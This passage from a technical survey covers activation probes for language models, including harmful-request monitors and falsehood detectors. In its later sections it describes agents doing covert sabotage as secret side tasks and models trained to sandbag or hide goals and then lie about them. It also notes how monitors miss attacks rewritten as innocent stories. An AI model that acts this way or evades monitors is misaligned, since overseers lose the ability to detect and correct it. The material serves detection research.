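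Csordás, Manning and colleagues give a clearer counterexample in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single state vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens drawn from a set of 30. In the smallest networks, each token has the same direction wherever it occurs in the sequence, and the size of the vector encodes its position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because each token must be peeled away to reach the next.

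Take two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and scale the first position by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence A, B, B becomes

1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.11)

To read it, we start with the largest component, which shows that the first token is A, and subtract (1, 0). That leaves (0, 0.11), so the second token is B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0, 0.01), so the third is also B. A linear probe cannot subtract one token before it reads the next. Across the eight possible sequences, the best linear rule gets the first token right in all eight, the second in six and the third in five.

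Csordás and colleagues found that, in networks with 64 units, neither a linear probe nor an MLP probe could decode the whole sequence at once, but a probe that removed each token before reading the next was 98% accurate. The usual comparison between a linear probe and an MLP would therefore not have revealed the information, because neither probe performed the right sequence of operations.

They confirmed the finding by editing the state to swap one token for another and checking whether the network then produced the altered sequence. The table gives the success rate of edits based on each of three hypotheses about how the network stores the sequence.

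| Hypothesis behind the edit | 64 units | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate subspace for each position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| A different magnitude for each position | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Magnitude edits worked in networks of every size, including large ones that store positions in separate subspaces, so their success alone does not show which representation a network uses. The evidence for the onion representation is that both linear edits failed in the smallest networks. These networks may differ from the large ones because they have too few dimensions. Separate directions for 30 tokens in nine positions would require 270 directions in a 64-dimensional space, while the onion needs only 30. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could form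 similar representations because they must fit many features into the residual stream, but they did not test this.

### The disagreement over geographic location

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether nonlinear probes predict a place's location better than linear ones. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) gave Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from the last token of each name. It compared linear probes with MLP probes of 256 hidden units, 60% of the way through each network. Each table cell gives R² for the linear probe, then for the MLP.

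| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.881 / 0.897 | 0.799 / 0.819 | 0.219 / 0.204 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.896 / 0.916 | 0.825 / 0.824 | 0.237 / 0.230 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.911 / 0.926 | 0.864 / 0.869 | 0.359 / 0.312 |

The MLP gained at most 0.02, which Gurnee and Tegmark take as strong evidence that the models represent location linearly. *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) studied two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and found that MLP probes consistently located cities more accurately than linear probes. The advantage was larger in GPT-Neo, and adding more than about three layers to the probe made little difference.

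The results may not conflict, because the studies differ in their models, their prompts and their measure of error. Gurnee and Tegmark used squared error in degrees. Chen and colleagues point out that this treats 180° east and 180° west as far apart although they are the same line. They compared their probes by distance along the Earth's surface, but the probes still had to output a longitude. Longitude jumps at that line, just as day numbers jump from 6 back to 0, and an MLP can fit the jump more easily than a linear probe can.

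One way to test this explanation would be to give both probes three targets that describe a point on a globe, where φ is latitude and λ is longitude:

(cos φ cos λ, cos φ sin λ, sin φ)

These targets have no jump, so if the MLP's advantage disappeared with them, it would have come from the choice of coordinates rather than from how the network represents places. In the Llama 2 comparison, the MLP scored lower than the linear probe on New York, even though an MLP can imitate a linear probe. This suggests that the MLP was overfitting or badly trained, so its small gains elsewhere may be underestimates.

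An accurate linear probe does not prove that the network has a map. Gurnee and Tegmark note that a network might only represent which country each place is in. A probe could then learn each country's latitude from its labels, multiply that country's feature by it and add up the results. This would put every place at the centre of its country, using geometry that came from the labels.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the models had learned coordinates by leaving whole countries out of the probes' training data. They measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to a target's true location than the target's own predicted position was, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For Llama 2 70B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the target's country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to the others but not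 in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the models have learned coordinates, since a hierarchy of regional features could produce a similar result.

Using the same kind of data in Llama 2 7B, *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits several smooth functions of a song, book or film's release date, rather than requiring the probe to predict the date itself. Each function is predicted linearly from the activation. The fitting process finds suitable functions, whereas for days of the week a researcher chooses the cosine and sine in advance. The method can therefore reveal a curve whose shape nobody guessed.

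### Why polynomials follow linear probes

If several linear outputs are not enough, an analyst has to choose which kind of nonlinear probe to try. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) derives an answer from the fact that the coordinates of an activation are partly arbitrary. For example, doubling one coordinate of a network's final activation and halving the weights that read it would leave the output unchanged. The argument has four steps.

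1. Suppose two networks give the same output scores for every input. Each multiplies its final activation by a readout matrix, so Λh = Λ\*h\*. If the activations h span all d dimensions and both matrices have rank d, we can undo Λ\* and obtain h\* = Mh, where M is an invertible matrix. If the readouts also add constants, the activations may differ by a fixed shift as well, so h\* = Mh + b. This is called an affine map.
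2. A probe f on the first network should have a counterpart on the second that gives every input the same score. To build it, we convert h\* back to h and apply f. If the family of permitted probes does not include this counterpart, a property could appear readable in one network and unreadable in the other, although the two behave identically.
3. To keep probes simple, Lee and Kondor require the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space. Every probe in it must be a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of functions.
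4. They prove that the only families that meet both requirements, apart from the one containing only zero, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives the linear probes, degree 2 adds squares and products of two coordinates, and so on.

The case of one coordinate shows why other functions fail. If a family contains x², it must also contain (x + b)² = x² + 2bx + b², which is a weighted sum of x², x and a constant, so those three functions are enough to build it. But a family that contains sin x must also contain sin 2x, sin 3x and every other rescaling. None of these is a weighted sum of the others, so no finite set of functions is enough to build the family.

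An MLP's first layer can absorb any affine map, so MLPs of a fixed width meet the requirement in step 2. The theorem therefore does not show that MLP probes depend on arbitrary coordinates. Fixed-width MLPs do fail the requirement in step 3, because the sum of two MLPs with 256 hidden units each may need 512. The case for polynomials over MLPs thus rests on a particular definition of simplicity.

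A full degree-2 polynomial is also large. With 4,096 coordinates it has about 8.4 million coefficients. Lee and Kondor reduce this with a low-rank form:

f(h) = Σ αᵣ (uᵣ · h + bᵣ)(vᵣ · h + cᵣ) + w · h + d

where the sum runs over r = 1 to R. Each term multiplies two linear readings of the activation. With R = 1, the probe has about 12,300 parameters and can still compute the product of two features. Changing coordinates does not increase the number of terms. By contrast, a probe limited to a few products of individual coordinates can fail completely when the coordinates change. The low-rank probes do not themselves form a linear space, since adding two with R = 1 can require R = 2, so the theorem does not single them out either. Support for them has to come from experiments.

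Lee and Kondor's main test on language used subject–verb agreement, which holds when both words are singular or both are plural, so it is again a product of two signs. They first trained 30 linear probes for properties of individual words and applied them to the subject and the verb. They then trained a second probe on the resulting 60 scores. The table gives AUROC for three sizes of the language model Pythia.

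| Second probe | 70 million parameters | 160 million | 410 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.755 |
| Full degree 2 | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.872 |
| Low-rank degree 2, R = 1 | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.955 |

The low-rank probe scored 16.8 to 20.0 points higher than the linear one. It also beat the full degree-2 probe, which fitted the training data almost perfectly but did worse on new data. The first set of probes also mattered, since linear and product-based probes on the raw activations scored 20 to 32 points below the low-rank probe.

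This experiment shows that a product helps a probe when the label is itself a product, but it does not show that Pythia represents agreement. Lee and Kondor paired subjects and verbs from different sentences so that the probe could not use clues from a shared sentence. Pythia therefore never processed the two words together, and the second probe computed their agreement itself.

Lee and Kondor prove the symmetry argument only for the final layer, where a linear readout connects the activation to the output. In the middle layers, where analysts usually probe, two networks with identical outputs might differ in more complicated ways, so other families of probes might be appropriate.

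### Linearity as a claim about one case

The onion representation refutes only the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. To make other claims of linearity testable, Lee and colleagues tie each one to a model, layer, feature and dataset, as mentioned earlier. In their definition, the feature is linearly represented in that setting if some matrix W and constant vector b satisfy

average loss between W h(x) + b and y(x) ≤ ε

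Here h(x) is the activation for input x, y(x) is the label, the average is over the dataset, and ε is the largest error the researcher will accept.

Changing any one of the four choices can change the answer. For OthelloGPT, redefining the feature changed it. The recurrent networks stored positions linearly with 1,024 units but not with 64. Lee and colleagues cite GloVe, a set of word vectors, as an example of the effect of changing the dataset. Adding and subtracting these vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but less than 30% in a larger test.

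According to the survey, the theoretical arguments for linear representations apply to the last layer, but the clearest linear structure in experiments appears in the middle layers, and most of the survey's nonlinear examples come from the last layer. Nobody has explained this mismatch. Many papers still cite earlier findings of linearity to justify using a linear method on a different feature or layer. By the survey's definition, evidence that one model represents grammatical gender linearly in its last layer does not justify assuming that another model represents truth linearly in its middle layers.

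## Larger probes, and questions put to the model before reading

An analyst can enlarge a probe on raw activations by raising its capacity or by letting it read more activations. More capacity helps when an activation encodes the property in a nonlinear form, such as the product of two signs. Reading more activations helps when the property is hard to find in any single one, for instance when a long document contains one harmful sentence and the probe reads only the last token.

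### Combining many tokens

Suppose a linear probe gives token j the score sⱼ = w · hⱼ + b. The simplest ways to turn n token scores into one are

mean: s = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n) / n

maximum: s = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, s_n

Averaging the activations and scoring the result gives the same number as scoring each token and averaging the scores. For the maximum, the order matters. Taking the largest value of each coordinate builds a vector from pieces of different tokens, and single coordinates of the residual stream usually mean little. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found that this made probes on GPT-4o's raw activations worse, although it helped with SAE latents. Scoring each token first and then taking the highest score avoids the problem.

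Both methods are sensitive to prompt length. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score +5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 100-token prompt the mean is (100 − 80)/100 = 0.2, which is above a cut-off of 0. In a 900,000-token prompt the mean is −0.9999, almost the same as the −1 it would be with no harmful tokens. The maximum is 5 in both cases, but a single harmless token above the cut-off causes a false alarm, and this is more likely in a longer prompt. If one harmless token in a million scores above the cut-off, independently of the others, the maximum raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts and 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts.

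An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It has two weight vectors, q for a token's importance and v for its score:

s = Σ aⱼ (v · hⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q · hᵢ)

If three tokens have scores v · h of −1, −1 and 4, and importances q · h of 0, 0 and 3, the third token gets 91% of the weight. The probe then outputs 3.5, while the unweighted mean of the scores is 0.7. If q is zero, every token gets equal weight and the attention probe becomes a mean probe. Most versions use several heads, each with its own q and v, and add up their outputs.

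The research group EleutherAI tested attention probes on two small Gemma models, adding a learned term to the probes that can favour early or late tokens. On one collection of datasets, mean probes generally beat last-token probes, and an attention probe with eight heads mostly beat both. An attention probe with one head had mixed results against mean probes. On a second collection, last-token probes generally beat mean probes, and the eight-head probe was not clearly better than last-token probes. An attention probe can imitate a last-token probe exactly by putting all its weight on the final position, so training must have failed to find the better solution. Attention probes are therefore most useful when the analyst doesn't know in advance which tokens carry the property.

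Attention probes also take little compute to run, because q is fixed. A monitor can keep two running sums per head, one of exp(q · h)(v · h) and one of exp(q · h), and divide the first by the second to get a score at any point. Kramár and colleagues point out that the compute therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and that the monitor doesn't have to store earlier activations.

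### The Gemini probes and long inputs

Kramár and colleagues compared such designs on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. The probes had to separate requests for help with cyberattacks from harmless ones, including legitimate security questions that look much like attacks. The main training set had 3,175 examples, none of them long. Each long test prompt had a request embedded in code from public repositories, and the harmless prompts among them averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

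Two of the designs were new. MultiMax first passes each activation through a small MLP, giving yⱼ, and then keeps only the highest-scoring token for each head:

s = Σ over heads of maxⱼ (v · yⱼ)

The rolling attention probe is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. A harmful passage can stand out from a long prompt this way, while a single odd token has less influence.

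The last column of the table combines errors on all nine test sets. It weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
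| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The mean probe missed almost every long attack, as expected from the dilution in the example above. The ordinary attention probe missed nearly as many, so learned weights alone were not enough. The moving average puts half its weight on the newest token, which makes it behave much like a maximum. It caught the attacks but also raised many false alarms. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. The rolling probe did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts.

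The linear probes in this table may be weaker than they could be. On a set of public datasets, Kramár and colleagues got a median AUROC of 0.814 from their linear probe, while ordinary logistic regression in earlier work had reached 0.944. They attribute the difference to training settings tuned for larger probes. EleutherAI likewise found that mean probes improved with a different optimiser. A comparison can therefore favour elaborate probes just because the simple ones are undertrained. Undertraining can't fully explain the results on long attacks, since the attention probe missed most of them too.

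Running a probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as running a language-model classifier. The two can also be combined in a cascade, where the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best cascade had a lower error than Flash alone while passing on only 8% of requests according to the paper's main text, or about 3% according to an appendix. The error bars overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

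Neither kind of classifier was robust to attackers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as innocent-looking stories, the rolling probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

### More capacity, one term at a time

A cascade can also run inside a single probe. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, build a polynomial probe whose terms a monitor can evaluate one degree at a time. If z is the average activation over a prompt's tokens, the score up to degree n is

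sₙ = b + w · z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · z)ᵏ

where k runs from 2 to n and r from 1 to R. The first two terms are a linear probe. Each further degree measures the activation along R learned directions, raises the results to the power k and adds them up with learned weights. Squares are enough to produce products, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Two directions at degree 2 can therefore compute the product of signs that defeats a linear probe.

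Oldfield and colleagues used five degrees and 64 directions per degree. For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, the linear part has 4,097 parameters and each later degree adds 262,208. They fit the linear probe first and froze it, then fit the squared terms to improve on its predictions, froze those, and continued through the higher degrees. When they trained all the terms together instead, stopping early gave unreliable results.

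At each degree, the monitor converts the score to a probability and stops if that probability is close enough to 0 or 1 (say, below 10% or above 90%). A prompt with a linear score of 3 has a probability of 95%, so the monitor flags it at once. A prompt with a score of 0.4 has a probability of 60%, so the monitor computes the squared terms. If these add −2.9, the score falls to −2.5 and the probability to 8%, and the monitor lets the prompt through. On Gemma-3-27B, this procedure often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

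The extra capacity helped only slightly, however. The table shows F1 on harmful prompts, a score out of 100 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught.

| Model | Linear | MLP | Polynomial, degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

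The polynomial probe beat the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points. The dataset has about 87,000 training prompts, so a shortage of data probably does not explain such small gains. But all three probes take the same averaged activation as input, and extra capacity cannot recover information that the averaging removed.

### Joining layers

The simplest probe over several layers joins their activations into one long vector and fits a linear probe to it:

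s = Σ w_ℓ · h_ℓ + b, summed over the chosen layers ℓ

A joined probe can read what the layers between two points in the model contributed, which a single-layer probe can't. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the activation at layer 40 minus the activation at layer 20 equals everything the layers in between added. A joined probe can read that difference by giving the two layers opposite weights. An ensemble, which trains one probe per layer and averages their outputs, is unlikely to find such pairs of weights because each probe trains alone. Joined probes need extra resources mainly during training. Kramár and colleagues store activations on disk so that they can try many designs quickly, and the storage grows with every layer added.

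Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two designs that join both layers and tokens. The first is a covariance probe, adapted from work at the interpretability company Goodfire. At each token, it joins the activations of six layers and reduces them to 64 numbers, gⱼ. It then measures how these numbers vary together across the n tokens:

C = (1/n) Σⱼ (gⱼ − ḡ)(gⱼ − ḡ)ᵀ

where ḡ is the average of the gⱼ. The probe takes a smoothed matrix square root S of C, computes 256 features of the form aᵀSb with learned vectors a and b, and passes them to a linear classifier together with 64 ordinary averages.

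Adding the covariance lets a probe distinguish texts that have the same mean. Suppose one text has two tokens with readings (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another has two with readings (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both texts have a mean of (0, 0). In the first, the two readings rise and fall together, so their covariance is +1. In the second, they move in opposite directions, so it is −1.

The other design, which Hollinsworth and colleagues call an axial probe, is a small transformer. It reduces every activation to 256 numbers and passes the grid of tokens and layers through four blocks. In each block, attention moves information along the tokens and then across the layers, which takes less computation than attention among all grid positions at once. With 100 tokens and six layers, the axial probe makes 6 × 100² + 100 × 6² = 63,600 comparisons per block instead of 600² = 360,000.

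### Detecting knowing falsehoods

In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues used these designs to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements a model makes but believes to be false. They compared the designs with ensembles of linear and MLP probes, which read the same six layers but only one token.

Their training set has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of which contain a falsehood. Most consist of a conversation from an existing dataset, a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply that is either true or false. In nearly every case, the falsehood contradicts either something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. The label therefore doesn't depend on which model reads the transcript, so the same data can be used to train probes for any competent model.

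The main test was quite different from this training data. Nine language models worked as agents with tools in 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a sabotage benchmark. In half the runs, the instructions also gave the agent a secret side task, such as sending $5,000 to a particular bank account. The probes had to distinguish the first act of sabotage in a run, and every step after it, from all other steps.

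After each step, the team appended the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and wrote in the answer themselves, once as "No." and once as "Yes." The final score was a contrast:

contrast = probe score with the false answer − probe score with the true answer

If an agent has committed sabotage, "No." is the false answer. Subtracting one score from the other cancels anything that raises both equally, such as an unusual topic.

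Every probe did much worse on the smallest model of each family. On most of the larger models, the four designs were within 0.05 AUROC of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model and the largest of the nine:

| Probe on Kimi K3 | Input | Parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | one token, six layers separately | 43,014 | 0.89 |
| MLP ensemble | one token, six layers separately | 11,013,126 | 0.94 |
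| Covariance | many tokens, six layers together | 5,538,177 | 0.98 |
| Axial | many tokens, six layers together | 8,134,401 | 0.98 |

The MLP ensemble has more parameters than either of the wide-span probes, so size alone can't explain why those probes score higher. Tuning may explain part of the gap, because the team chose all training settings on another model. On held-out transcripts, the best settings for Kimi K3 would have raised the MLP's average AUROC from 0.917 to 0.946, still well below the wide-span probes, which reached almost 0.999 on the same transcripts. The gap on Kimi K3 was larger on a second sabotage benchmark, BashArena, where the wide-span probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 and the two ensembles scored 0.73 to 0.85.

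It is unclear why Kimi K3 differs. Its format keeps the agent's earlier reasoning in the transcript, which might favour the wide-span probes because they read many tokens. But those probes gained no advantage on Nemotron-3 models when the team kept the earlier reasoning in those transcripts too.

The four designs differed more on held-out transcripts of the same kind as the training data than on sabotage in SHADE-Arena, where their scores were close together. On the held-out transcripts for Qwen3.5-397B, the axial probe scored 0.998 and the covariance probe 0.997, while the single-layer probes averaged 0.956 for the MLP and 0.925 for the linear version. A design's advantage on data like the training set is thus a poor guide to its advantage in use. More training data still helped, and performance was still rising at the full training set.

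The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language-model monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The difference was larger at a 1% false-positive rate, where the covariance probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps across the two benchmarks than a monitor built on Kimi K3.

### Models trained to hide a goal

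A careful reader can at least see the sabotage in an agent's transcript, but a model that denies having a hidden goal writes the same sentence whether or not the denial is true. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had tested probes on such denials a few months earlier in *Did you lie?*, with discouraging results.

The researchers trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to behave in a particular way and deny it when asked. For example, some assumed that the user was a woman, and others deliberately did badly at maths questions in English. The models mentioned the behaviour in their written reasoning, which was evidence that the denials were lies.

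To train its own method, the Did-You-Lie probe, the team asks a model which countries famous cities are in, with instructions to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and keep lying. The team then asks "did you lie?" and trains the probe on a single layer's activation at the model's yes-or-no answer. The team also tested an earlier design, the Apollo probe, which averages a linear score over the tokens of the reply.

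Both probes worked well when a prompt told an ordinary model to lie, but much less well on the models trained to hide something:

| Probe | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

These are medians, and balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was close to guessing, but its AUROC was 0.75, meaning that it ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four. Much of its failure therefore came from the cut-off, which the team had set using unrelated, ordinary requests.

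To find out what caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues took a model that had not been trained on the secret about the user's gender and put the secret in its instructions. The Did-You-Lie probe then scored an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93, so training the secret into the model had probably made the lies harder to detect. But the instructions also put the secret in the text, where the model could easily retrieve it.

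Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of these models and got a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The studies differ in several ways:

| | Did-You-Lie probe | Axial probe |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | the model's own answers about cities | 163,016 varied transcripts |
| Input | one layer, one token | six layers, all tokens of the last two turns |
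| Where it reads | the answer to "did you lie?" | the denial itself |
| Models tested | versions of Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 | versions of Qwen3.6 only |

Single-layer linear probes trained on the larger dataset let the team separate out the effect of the probe's design. Their medians ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. At the best layer, the design accounts for 0.09 of the 0.19 difference between the studies, leaving about 0.11 for the training data and everything else. At the worst layer, the design accounts for the whole difference. The Did-You-Lie probe probably did not just need more capacity, because Cooney and colleagues had included a two-layer MLP in their search. They had suggested probes over several layers as a next step.

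The comparison favors the newer result because the axial probe read the denials with the model's written reasoning still in the context, and in these examples the reasoning contains the secret. When the team removed the reasoning and added a question about truthfulness, the median over the same seven models was 0.90. This is still far above 0.75, and it is a fairer estimate for a model whose written reasoning doesn't contain the secret.

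Tests on an eighth model, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves, show that the probe responds to more than the wording of a denial. The model promotes a fictional cloud company, but only to users whom the system prompt labels as enterprise customers. With a cut-off that flagged about 2% of the model's honest answers, the probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers. When the label was "free", the model had no such goal, and the probe flagged only 2% of nearly identical denials.

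### Asking the model before reading

An analyst can also keep the probe simple and have the model do more of the computation, by asking it a question before reading its activations. Tillman and Mossing call this prompted probing. To check a passage for violence, they insert it into a new prompt that ends with "Does the passage contain violence?" and asks for a yes or no. They then apply a linear probe to the activation at the last token, just before the model answers.

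The activation at the last token of a passage mainly helps predict what comes next, so any sign of violence may remain at earlier tokens. When the prompt includes the question, the model has to judge whether the passage is violent to answer, so attention gathers the relevant information at the last position. The model thus does the pooling that an attention probe would otherwise have to learn.

Tillman and Mossing tested this on GPT-4o with four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and judging whether the model's own answers to obscure factual questions were correct. Prompted probes beat ordinary last-token probes, especially when there were few labelled examples. They also generalized well from English to other languages and from single messages to conversations. In all four comparisons, they did at least as well on the new data as ordinary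 probes with the same score on familiar data. Ordinary probes caught up as the number of examples grew, which suggests the information was already there and the question mainly made it easier to find.

An ordinary probe needs no extra tokens, but this method takes more compute because the model has to process the passage again. Suppose we check a 1,000-token conversation for ten kinds of content, with a 40-token question for each. If each question comes before the passage, the model must process about 10 × 1,040 = 10,400 tokens. If the questions come after it, the model can process the passage once and reuse that work, for a total of 1,000 + 10 × 40 = 1,400 tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the question last worked almost as well.

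The wording of the question matters more for weak models. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried three follow-up questions on the sabotage transcripts. The choice of question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by no more than 0.06 on the Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more. Adding an example to the conversation can also help. Their axial probe had an AUROC of only 0.63 on the model that hides its poor performance at maths, but this rose to 0.93 when they placed one of the model's deliberately bad answers earlier in the conversation.

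### What a probe adds to the model's own answer

Once we have asked the model a question, we could simply use its answer. This takes no training data and no access to activations, only the probabilities of the possible replies. Hollinsworth and colleagues score the answer as

self-report = log P(reply that admits the falsehood) − log P(reply that denies it)

The score can be informative even if the model always denies lying. Suppose it is −2 after a lie and −6 after an honest statement. The model gives the admission a probability of 12% in the first case and 0.2% in the second. It will nearly always choose the denial, but the score is still higher after the lie.

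On the eight models with hidden goals, self-report had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the axial probe, which had the highest median of the four probe designs. AUROC varied widely between models. The last two columns give the share of lies caught at a false-positive rate of 2%.

| What the model hides | AUROC, probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies caught, probe | Lies caught, self-report |
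|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers users towards animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Does badly at maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
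| Promotes a cloud company | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |

Each method had the higher AUROC on four of the eight. An auditor who didn't know what a model was hiding couldn't tell in advance which method to trust, which is a reason to run both. Adding the two scores together is less certain to help. When Tillman and Mossing combined a prompted probe with the model's own answer, the combination did only about as well as the better of the two. Even that would be useful for a model with a hidden goal, but learning to weight the two scores requires labelled lies, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model doesn't have.

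In other settings the probe has a clearer advantage. At a 1% false-positive rate on the two sabotage benchmarks, the best probe for each of the three largest agents caught more sabotage than self-report did. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested models developed in China on politically sensitive questions. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, while self-report ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen3.5 models and was perfect on Kimi K3. Tillman and Mossing found that, given enough training examples, even ordinary probes detected GPT-4o's factual errors much better than the model's own yes-or-no answers did. They warn that their questions were not carefully engineered and that the model had no chance to reason before answering, so self-report could probably do better.

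Another advantage of an ordinary probe is that it reads activations the model computes anyway, without adding a question the model could react to. Tillman and Mossing point out that a monitoring prompt could itself become a signal. If a model had learned to cover up for unsafe outputs, a question about safety might trigger the cover-up, making both the answer and the activations behind it suspect. Prompted probes and the contrast scores of Hollinsworth and colleagues lack this protection.

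## Probing sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations

Unlike adding a question to the prompt, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) changes only the probe's input, not the model's computation. An analyst can then fit a linear probe to the few features in the SAE's learned dictionary that matter for the property being probed.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of m latents, z:

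z = σ(W(h − b₀) + c)

Each row of the matrix W measures one pattern in the activation, b₀ and c are constants, and the function σ sets most of the results to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction dᵢ per latent:

ĥ = b₀ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The reconstruction error, ε = h − ĥ, is the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reproduce. Training minimizes the average size of ε while keeping few latents active at once. In the original design, σ is ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the latents keeps them sparse. A TopK SAE instead keeps only the k largest values, and a JumpReLU SAE keeps every value above a threshold.

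For example, suppose b₀ and c are zero and the rows of W are the same as the three directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). For the activation h = (1.28, 1.54), the entries of Wh are 1.28, 1.54 and 2.00. A TopK SAE with k = 1 keeps only the largest, so z = (0, 0, 2) and ĥ = (1.2, 1.6). The error is (0.08, −0.06), and its squared length is about 0.25% of the activation's.

The SAE that Tillman and Mossing trained for GPT-4o has about 512,000 latents, of which 64 are active at each token, and its first stage of training used 136 billion tokens. Because so few latents are active at once, each tends to correspond to one recurring pattern. Researchers identify the pattern by reading the texts that activate the latent most, or by having a language model read them and write a label.

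The encoder computes a sparse description in a single pass. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) notes that this only approximates the best sparse description, and that the approximation is worst when features are correlated or form a hierarchy, as is often the case in real networks.

### Fitting a probe to a few latents

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, first run the labelled examples through the network and the encoder. They then rank every latent by how much its average differs between the two classes:

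gapᵢ = |average of zᵢ over positive examples − average of zᵢ over negative examples|

Researchers keep the k latents with the largest gaps (k is usually 16 or 128) and fit logistic regression to those alone, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.

This ranking depends on scale. A latent that averages 20 on positive examples and 17 on negative ones has a gap of 3, so it outranks a latent that is always 1 on positives and 0 on negatives, even though the second separates the classes perfectly. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, note this weakness but add that rescaling seems to help only when k is below about 32. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids the problem by using the mutual information between the class and whether the latent is active to rank latents.

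A probe trained on 16 sparse autoencoder latents might be expected to do well for three reasons. If a few latents match the concept, a probe restricted to them is less likely to pick up misleading cues. Its weights are readable because each belongs to a latent that can be inspected. It may also need fewer examples, since it fits 16 weights instead of one for each of the roughly 3,500 activation coordinates in a model like Gemma-2-9B.

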